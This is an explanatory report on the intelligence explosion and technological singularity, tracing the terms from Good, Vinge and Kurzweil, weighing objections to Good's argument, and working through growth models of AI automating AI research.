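# The intelligence explosion and the technological singularity: the argument from compounding AI progress

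## What "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence, driven by AI itself, that would compress years of advances into months or less. People build AI systems by doing research, writing programs and designing chips. If AI systems become good at that work, they can help build better systems, which do the same work better still, and each round may come faster than the last. The technological singularity is an older and looser idea, a supposed point at which technical change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. An explosion could happen without a singularity, and some meanings of "singularity" don't require AI to build AI, though writers often present the two as a single event in which the explosion causes the singularity.

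### Where the words come from

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965). Good imagined a machine that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and Good held that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

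"Singularity" goes back a little further. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation of the 1950s in which John von Neumann said that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary human progress in mind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word to superhuman minds. His essay for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Such intelligence would speed up progress, including progress in making still more intelligent entities, which is Good's loop. But Vinge stressed the failure of foresight. He called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded", and he thought science-fiction writers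 had noticed it first, because their most careful extrapolations now reached a point they could not see past.

Vinge argued for the wall by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would be roughly as far beyond humans as humans are beyond animals. Vinge recognized that speed alone might not be enough, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never reach one human insight. So he distinguished "weak" superhumanity, which is human-level thought at high speed, from a "strong" kind that he admitted he could not describe precisely. He also described how the singularity might not happen. If nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, the feedback loop would never start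 and hardware would stop improving.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word its largest audience and changed its meaning again. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to build the next, so the pace of change keeps rising. He used "singularity" for the period when change becomes fast enough to "rupture" human history. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, described it as a merger of people with their machines. In both texts he wrote that growth rates would stay finite, so his singularity is not a mathematical one, where a quantity goes to infinity.

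### Three ideas under one word

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity. Accelerating change, Kurzweil's idea, holds that technological progress has always sped up further progress, so the future will bring more change than people expect from what they have seen in their own lifetimes. The event horizon, Vinge's idea, holds that people can no longer predict events once minds smarter than ours shape them. The intelligence explosion, the idea of Good and of Yudkowsky himself, holds that intelligence which can improve intelligence creates a feedback loop. Some lists are longer. *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), for instance, separates technology that improves technology from intelligence that improves intelligence, and counts the arrival of superintelligence alone as another meaning.

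Any of Yudkowsky's three ideas can hold without the other two. Suppose the pace of invention doubles every decade for a century, with human engineers doing all the inventing and forecasters keeping up. That is accelerating change, but Vinge would not have called it a singularity; without superhuman minds, he wrote, people would only get a glut of technical riches. Or suppose biologists find a way to raise human intelligence far above its present range. Vinge counted this among his routes to the singularity, alongside superhuman computers, computer networks that "wake up" and very close links between people and machines. The future would then be as hard to predict as if a machine had taken over, though no AI had improved any AI and progress might have been steady until then. AI could also improve AI while forecasts remain accurate, if the gains are small or fall in one narrow field.

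The bolder versions of the three ideas conflict. A forecaster who extends today's curves to the end of the century, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that prediction still works after that point and that superhuman AI doesn't change the curves. The event horizon contradicts the first assumption, and the intelligence explosion contradicts the second. Kurzweil saw part of this conflict and sided with prediction, since he thought people could say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

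The ambiguity came back in 2026, when heads of AI companies began to announce that the singularity had arrived. In ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), the threshold is technology that can improve itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the word more broadly in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), to describe AI that speeds up science and technology as a whole until people struggle to keep pace. He quoted Vinge's line about discarding models but spent much of the speech on what to expect in the coming years, which would be hard to predict if we had already crossed an event horizon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke only of the "foothills", according to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that as far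 as he knew none of the executives had defined the word. His complaint is fair, since whether the singularity has arrived depends almost entirely on the definition. If it is an event horizon, people may not even be able to tell from the inside that they have crossed it. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares it to falling into a black hole, where the traveller passes the point of no return and everything looks the same as before.

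Researchers who work on measurement have mostly dropped the word "singularity". AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, notes that specialists in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) no longer use it much. They argue about the feedback loop, which they need more precise terms to describe.

### The vocabulary of feedback

Compute is the computing power that goes into developing and running AI systems. Developers spend it on training, which fits a model to data, on experiments that test ideas for later models, and on inference, which means running a finished model. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a given level of capability requires. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,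 give a concrete case. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. (The yardstick is how well a model predicts text.)

A factor of 700 is about nine and a half doublings, or one every nine months. If that doubling time holds constant, the growth is exponential, meaning the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than one percent of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. Their doubling time never changed, although the owner thinks their growth suddenly sped up. Kurzweil calls this moment of surprise the "knee of the curve", which is misleading because an exponential curve has no knee, and the place where it seems to bend depends on the scale of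 the graph.

In the debate about an intelligence explosion, acceleration means that the doubling time itself gets shorter, so progress can be very fast without accelerating. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and on paper the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. This is a property of the equation called a finite-time singularity, and one can use the equation without believing that anything real would follow it to the end.

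A feedback loop exists wherever the output of a system today becomes an input to it tomorrow. By that standard, as Cunningham and colleagues remark, most technologies arguably have one. "Recursive self-improvement" is a murkier term. Some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which takes in nearly everything since the dawn of humanity, while others keep it for a technology that has fully automated the process. Here it means AI contributing, to any degree, to the making of better AI. In that modest sense it is already under way. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. (Clark is among the paper's many authors, as is OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, so the companies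 that would carry out such an explosion had a hand in describing it.)

Research involves more than writing code. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research and development "automatable" once AI can make technical improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at the same cost. The term describes what AI is able to do, so a company could reach that point and still keep its researchers, because of regulation or because new practices spread slowly. AI research becomes automated when companies hand the work over to AI.

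Neither condition settles whether progress speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Those inputs have been growing fast enough that progress could accelerate without any help from AI. The paper collects estimates that put staff growth at leading laboratories at two to three times a year, and growth in the stock of AI chips at about 3.3 times a year. The test is therefore whether, with staff and chips held fixed, algorithmic efficiency would grow at a higher rate when its level is higher.

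The two papers, both from 2026, define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. This report uses the wider definition. The strict one is exact, but no real event could satisfy it because, as Chan and colleagues point out, some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The wider definition describes something that could happen, but it is vague about how many years and how few months, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that defining it precisely remains future work.

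Self-sustaining acceleration is not enough for an explosion in the wider sense. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold one year and 3.1-fold the next on unchanged inputs, the acceleration would be self-sustaining, but hardly anyone outside the laboratories would notice. Chan and colleagues do treat such acceleration as necessary for an explosion that runs on software advances alone, with the stock of chips roughly constant.

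### Four hard cases

Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, and better chips run better design software. Now that AI helps design chips, this feedback loop is also a small case of recursive self-improvement, but it has not become a self-sustaining acceleration. Steady progress in semiconductors has taken ever more research effort, so it would have slowed with a fixed number of engineers. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could come to do nearly all the steps of the work, whereas a design tool speeds up only a few.

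A laboratory could hand over every research task to AI and still see its algorithmic efficiency double every nine months, as before. It would have recursive self-improvement by even the most demanding definition, but no intelligence explosion. This can happen if each generation of AI supplies more and better research labour while the next advance becomes harder to find in the same proportion. Good overlooked this possibility when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and Cunningham and colleagues note that other writers have also treated full automation as enough for an explosion. Perfectly steady progress would be a coincidence, since a slight change in either direction would make growth fade or speed up. In another case, the pace might rise tenfold as the laboratory automates, with people and chips held constant, and then stay at the new level. A year of progress at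 the old pace would then take about five weeks. This would meet the wider definition of an explosion, even though the acceleration was self-sustaining only for a time.

Bursts that end may be the normal case. Cunningham and colleagues call them "growth spurts" and show how one arises if training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress is quick at first. But even if AI reduces the compute needed for that process to zero, the other process still needs as much as before, so overall efficiency only doubles. At the GPT-2 rate, that is nine months' worth of progress. Getting it in a single month would be striking but would fall short of an explosion, because it compresses months of progress rather than years. A burst that delivered five years' worth before stalling would count. Stalling can't disqualify it,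 since physical limits would eventually stop any acceleration.

The last case is an explosion confined to mathematics and code. It is a serious possibility because the feedback loop only requires AI to get better at finding improvements to AI, not at nursing or running a factory. Cunningham and colleagues model this by splitting capabilities into "narrow" ones that feed back into AI research and "broad" ones that matter to the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones. Mathematics and code are also easier to improve by trial and error because computers can quickly check a proof or time a program. Chan and colleagues allow that the systems an explosion produces might be superhuman in only some domains, so a narrow explosion still counts as an intelligence explosion. Superhuman mathematics alone does not count, because AI can become very good at proofs through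 human effort and more chips, without the loop.

A narrow explosion would not necessarily bring on a technological singularity. Cunningham and colleagues think skills might carry over from code to work that is harder to check. But even a generally superhuman AI would have to wait for laboratory experiments, for suppliers of specialised materials to set up and for regulators' approval. Chan and colleagues accept that these delays could keep the rest of technology advancing at roughly its usual speed.

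## I. J. Good's argument and the objections to each premise

Good's argument takes up only a few lines of his paper, and some of its steps are missing. With those filled in, it runs as follows:

1. A machine can far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on.
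5. The gains do not shrink away as the steps go on.
6. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

Good states the second premise and draws the third from it. He introduces the first by defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one with the ability that premise describes. Good thought people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both to design one. The fourth premise is implicit, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good's lines leave out the fifth, and most of the dispute since then has been about it.

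The third step also needs support. If a machine can design better machines than people can, it does not obviously follow that it can design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing argument in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first machine, then it is one of the machines people can design. A better designer than people can improve on the best of those machines, so it can design one better than itself. Its successor is a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies to it.

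Good's argument applies to each new machine in turn, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. If the first machine is 10 percent better than its designers, the second 5 percent better than the first, the third 2.5 percent better than the second, and so on, every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed. But all of them remain less than 22 percent better than the original designers.

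A teacher in a Berkeley audience made a similar point with a parody, which Chalmers recounts in a reply to critics, also titled *The Singularity*. The teacher defined a "superteacher" as someone who surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10 percent better produces pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and he suspects that the brain's capacity would set a limit anyway. AI design may be different, but because the two arguments have the same form, the difference would have to lie in facts about AI design.

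### Chalmers's version: AI, AI+ and AI++

Chalmers rebuilt the argument around three levels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, resource shortages, deliberate prevention or a lack of interest in continuing. On his timescale, AI arrives within centuries, and each later level follows within decades of the one before.

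Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Programmers can usually improve a program, and they can extend a learning process, but improving some other methods would not yield greater intelligence. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, for example, but Chalmers notes that getting better at it would not produce smarter children. Similarly, emulating a brain more faithfully would not make it smarter.

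The third premise is Good's loop. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This rules out the shrinking series above. It is a strong claim, and Chalmers accepts that it may not hold indefinitely, but it only has to hold until AI++ is reached. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation gains 10 percent, that takes 49 generations.

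### Yudkowsky's question and Bostrom's ratio

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated self-improvement as an investment in which an AI uses its thinking to improve its programs or hardware, and the return is an ability to think more or better. He illustrated the question of how large that return is with the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The pile's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons to which each neutron led. With k at 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a few of the neutrons were released late. Without that delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. An explosion therefore depends on both the return on each round of improvement and the time a round takes.

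Yudkowsky also set out the case for a "fizzle". On many problems in computer science, steady gains in performance take exponentially more computing power. If self-improvement works like that, an AI that puts in w units of work gets back only the logarithm of w. For 1,000 units, the return (using natural logarithms) is 6.908. Adding that return to the original 1,000 units raises the total return to 6.915, and further rounds add less than a hundred-thousandth.

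Yudkowsky's main evidence that an intelligence explosion would not fizzle is human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a hundred times. If each step up in intelligence required exponentially more time or brain tissue, the fossil record should show much longer intervals or much larger brains. This is suggestive, but Yudkowsky calls the comparison oversimplified. It also measures the returns from natural selection on brains, which may be a poor guide to the returns from an AI's work on code.

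Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the effort and the difficulty into one ratio, which the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) examines in *Against the singularity hypothesis*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. Once an AI does the designing, effort grows with its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, but possibly quite slowly. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the rate of change proportional to I squared. In his example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

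He drew the assumption from the history of computing. If capacity doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant design effort, each month added more units than the month before for the same effort, so the effort per unit must have been falling. If an AI then contributes design effort that also grows, the doublings speed up.

### Is there one thing for the machine to surpass people at?

Older critics denied the first premise. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that no machine can match the human mind. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computer could emulate human thought, while John Searle and Ned Block held that an emulation might not have a mind. Chalmers answers that the argument does not require an AI to be an ordinary computer, and that one can measure intelligence by behaviour alone. Machines that acted superintelligently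 would transform the world whether or not they had minds. Thorstad, who rejects the conclusion, grants human-level AI for the sake of argument.

The objection that intelligence is not a single quantity is harder to answer. People and machines have many abilities, and there may be no correct way to combine them into one measure. If there is none, neither "more intelligent" nor a percentage gain in intelligence has a clear meaning.

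Chalmers replies by dropping the word "intelligence". His argument needs only some capacity G such that a gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G. Programming ability is a candidate. He then needs a second capacity, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough, such as skill at scientific reasoning. If G explodes, so does H. This works, but it replaces one vague premise with two factual ones, either of which could be false. Programming ability may not amplify itself, or it may do so without improving, say, the ability to make peace. Chalmers expects enough abilities to rise together to make an explosion interesting, though he calls this an open question.

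### Can a mind improve itself apart from its surroundings?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, disputed the middle step of Good's argument in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain relies on a body, an upbringing, tools, books and other people, and children who grow up without human company never acquire most human abilities. Billions of brains have existed, and none has designed a mind greater than itself. Civilization might do so, but it is a different kind of thing from a brain. An AI that rewrote its own code would be improving one part of a system whose other parts hold it back. Chollet added that science already improves its own tools, yet advances at a fairly steady pace while the resources put into it grow exponentially.

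Earlier critics had objected to Chalmers that intelligence depends on a body and a culture, and he replied that AI developers could provide both by giving an AI a robot body and placing it among other intelligent systems. This is a good answer to the picture of an isolated, disembodied AI, which Good encourages by writing about a single machine. What improves could instead be a large population of AI researchers who share tools and results. But the reply also implies that if the surroundings matter, they have to improve too, and some of them, such as experiments and factories, may improve slowly.

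On the steady pace of science, Yudkowsky had pointed out that people have never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains larger or faster. Agriculture, science and computers all came from brains of much the same design. The history Chollet cites therefore shows what happens when tools improve but researchers' brains don't. It doesn't show what happens when both improve, which is a reason to doubt Chollet's confidence but isn't yet evidence for an explosion.

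### Do the gains shrink away?

Thorstad disputes the fifth premise. He takes the hypothesis to be that growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that Chalmers has hardly any. Chalmers wrote that the small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

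Thorstad's positive case is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, much as fishing a pond gets harder once the easy fish are caught. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty depends on which discoveries remain, not on who is looking for them. Even a slight decline in discoveries per hour of research adds up over many cycles of self-improvement.

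The best reply to the objection that ideas get harder to find is that each improvement in Good's loop also produces better researchers, or more of them. The growing difficulty is not a sufficient objection by itself, because what matters is whether the researchers improve faster. Thorstad's own figures show why. Against Bostrom, he points out that design effort in computing was far from constant. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace by adding much more labour and capital. That refutes Bostrom's reading of the history. But at one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over the same period. If research effort had grown in step with the chips, it would also have grown three-million-fold, far more than the eighteenfold increase needed to hold the pace.

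That calculation assumes that twice the chip capacity yields twice the useful research, which is far from certain. It doesn't assume that better chips make an AI proportionately more intelligent, because the chips could instead run more copies of the same AI. Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves smarter.

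Thorstad also objects that one process that nobody can speed up may hold back all the rest, and that any growth eventually meets physical limits. Neither objection establishes where growth would stop. Yudkowsky notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so physical limits allow for machines much faster than the brain. A single slow process is a more serious obstacle because it could stall the loop early.

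Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. Yudkowsky answers that anyone who expects no explosion must defend the negation of each argument for one, and that there is no known reason why AI should suddenly get harder to improve just past the human level. He is right about a sudden increase in difficulty, but Thorstad's argument needs only a gradual one, and his pond analogy gives some reason to expect it.

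### The chess record and the choice of scale

Thorstad's remaining objection is that growth in computing power produces much less than proportionate growth in intelligence. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, its exponential growth would require computing power to grow even faster. Thorstad challenges anyone who thinks these are the wrong measures to name one that shows consistent exponential gains.

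Chess itself supplies one. Ord, answering papers that describe chess progress as merely linear, points out that the usual chess rating, Elo, is a logarithm. In the model behind it each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Elo takes the logarithm of strength and adjusts it so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Imagine a program that gains 400 points every decade while its opponent stays at 2,000:

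| Time | Program's Elo rating | Odds of beating the opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 years | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 20 years | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 years | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially and the expected score flattens out. All three columns describe the same games.

So the straight line is not evidence that chess programs improved slowly, and the odds are not evidence of an explosion. Chalmers granted in 2010 that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithm. Bostrom's ratio has the same weakness, because recalcitrance that falls as 1/I is constant if we measure intelligence by the logarithm of I.

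Part of Thorstad's objection may still hold after the change of scale. A gain of about 120 Elo points doubles the odds. If doubling a program's computing power adds fewer points than that, then strength lags behind computing power even on the scale that makes chess progress look exponential. But chess programs also improved through better software. By Yudkowsky's figures, IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. The comparison is rough, but taken at face value it gives Deep Rybka 3 odds of about 18 to 1 against Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power. That difference came from better software, and an AI working on AI would look there first for improvements.

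Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the test for a finite-time singularity therefore gives the same answer for both. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the scale. The wider definition of an intelligence explosion, years of advances in months, mostly avoids this problem because it is based on time. A program that gains the next 400 Elo points in one year instead of ten has sped up tenfold, whichever scale in the table is used. The relevant measure for the feedback loop is how much AI research a system can do and how quickly, and a chess rating is at best a distant proxy for that.

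### What survives

The objections undermine Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but an explosion remains possible, and the two sides disagree about that less than they seem to. Thorstad does not say an explosion is physically impossible. Chalmers claims only that the argument is worth taking seriously, and thinks that if anything stops the process, it will most likely be people or AIs choosing not to continue. Neither found a premise that is plainly false. If each gain in the ability to do AI research brings a large enough further gain, for enough rounds, an explosion follows.

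Good's premises don't establish how many generations pass before the returns fall off, which determines how far the process goes, or how long each generation takes, which determines how fast it goes. If each generation again brings a gain of 10 percent, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. At one generation a year, that is 49 years, which is within the "decades" that Chalmers allows and wouldn't look like an explosion to anyone living through it. At one generation a week, it takes less than a year.

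## When a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

In the simplest model, one number decides whether the gains shrink away. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that the speed at which A rises depends only on how high it already is:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the amount A gains per unit of time, and the constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p measures how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. When A is 1 percent higher, it gains about p percent more in the same time.

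Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1), which is the gain as a fraction of the current level. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. A never stops growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is 0, for instance, A gains the same amount every year. If p is 1, the growth rate stays at k and A grows exponentially. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A. Growth is then hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity at a definite date. This is called a finite-time singularity.

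The doubling times show why. Each doubling has to add twice as much to A as the last one did, but A rises 2^p times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long. With p = 2 that factor is one half, which gives the series of twelve, six and three months from the first section. (Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/I also amounts to p = 2.) With p = 1.5 the factor is about 0.71. If the factor is below 1, the doubling times have a finite sum, which is 1/((p−1)g) when A starts out growing at a rate g.

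### Where p comes from

The economist Charles Jones, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), wrote down an equation for how research produces technology that most recent models of AI progress start from:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. Doubling the speed of progress takes twice as many researchers if λ = 1 and four times as many if λ = 0.5. In the last term, β measures diminishing returns. The larger it is, the faster the growth rate falls as A rises.

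With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, so growth fades. Technology has nevertheless grown roughly exponentially, which Jones explained by a growing population that kept supplying more researchers. If L keeps doubling at regular intervals, A eventually doubles λ/β times for each doubling of L. This ratio is r, the returns to research. If A ran ahead for a while, further advances would get harder faster than the workforce grew, and progress would slow down again. Growth can therefore be exponential without p being exactly 1, as long as the number of human researchers keeps growing this way.

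The research organisation Forethought defines r slightly differently in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). There, r is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the effort so far, doubles. In steady exponential growth, cumulative effort doubles whenever current effort does, so the two definitions give the same value.

Now let AI do the research. The amount of AI labour is the compute C that a laboratory devotes to research multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, because if each AI researcher needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

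dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, δC^λ is a constant, so this is the growth equation again with p = 1 + λ − β. So p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when r exceeds 1. Each doubling of A doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but also makes further advances harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find the same inequality for a whole economy in which machines do the research and rising output pays for more machines.

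Extra chips speed up progress but don't change p. If a laboratory doubles its compute once, progress becomes 2^λ times as fast, and whether it then accelerates or fades still depends on λ and β. The derivation also assumes that AI labour is the only input to research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds compute for experiments as a second, fixed input, which effectively lowers λ.

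Ord writes "r" for the exponent that this report calls p. This exponent and the returns to research are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1, but away from the threshold they usually differ. For example, when λ = 1, an exponent of 1.5 means that β = 0.5 and the returns to research are 2.

The speed of an acceleration also depends on more than r. The growth equation depends on p − 1, which equals β(r − 1). Returns of 2 could come from λ = 1 and β = 0.5, or from λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If A initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year, the model blows up after 2.9 years with the larger pair and after 5.8 years with the smaller one. This matters because researchers can often estimate only the ratio of λ to β from historical data. Trammell and Korinek point out that, in a well-known set of estimates, λ and β could both be high or both be low.

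### The same laboratory with three values of β

Take a laboratory that has handed all its research to AI and holds its compute fixed. Let λ be 1, and let A start out growing at a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69, per year, the rate that doubles a quantity every year if it stays constant. Only β differs between the rows:

| β | r | p | First three doublings, in years | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
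|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.85, 0.60, 0.42 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.4, 2.9, 5.8 | about 1,480 years |

With β = 0.5, each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce but makes progress only about 1.4 times as hard, so the growth rate rises by 41 percent. The first thousandfold gain takes 2.8 years, the second about a month and the third about a day. In the model, A becomes infinite after 2.9 years. With β = 2, each doubling of A still doubles the workforce but makes progress four times as hard, so the growth rate halves.

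The three laboratories look much alike at first. All are fully automated, use the same compute and begin at the same pace. After a year, A has risen by a factor of about 2.3 in the fastest laboratory and 1.7 in the slowest, a gap that rough measurements of AI capability could easily miss.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the threshold as a "reproduction number", like the number of people each person with a disease infects. It is the strength of the feedback, multiplied by the share of the potential gain that survives the development process, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. In the model above, the strength of the feedback is λ, none of the potential gain is lost, and progress gets harder at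 rate β, so the reproduction number is r.

Burtsev's version explicitly accounts for losses. If half of the potential gain is lost in testing and review before it reaches the next model, a loop with r = 2 only just reaches the threshold. The version also covers laboratories that learn from each other. A laboratory with a reproduction number of 0.6 could not sustain an acceleration alone. But if two such laboratories each gain as much from the other's improvements as from their own, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.2.

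Burtsev warns that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A company that hires quickly and buys many chips can advance very fast even if its reproduction number is well below 1, and a company whose number has just risen above 1 may look the same as before.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

Others had put the loop into equations before Jones. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined AI researchers who run on the computers they help to improve. In the simplest form of the idea, as Ord retells it, computing speed first doubles in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

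If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, p = 2. With λ = 1, that requires β = 0, so the simple version leaves out the growing difficulty of research. Ord acknowledges this, along with the capital that chipmaking has needed and the time it takes to produce a new generation of chips.

Solomonoff's own version modelled spending more carefully. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years with the human research community alone, and every two years once an equally large community of AIs joins it. The AI community grows only as fast as someone buys machines for it. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, research capacity equal to that of all human computer scientists, his equations reach infinity in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth between 21 and 22. A budget a hundred times smaller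 makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices make up for most of the difference.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations stop being valid nearby, and he pointed out that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies kept arriving. He still thought the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold within 11 years.

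In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) tested how much he could weaken the feedback and still have computer speed become infinite in a finite time. In his model, computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and knowledge makes computers faster. If each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, speed does become infinite in a finite time. Moravec thought this assumption too optimistic, since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, perhaps because computers become both faster and more numerous, it again becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec was surprised to find that the boundary lay between these two modest-looking assumptions.

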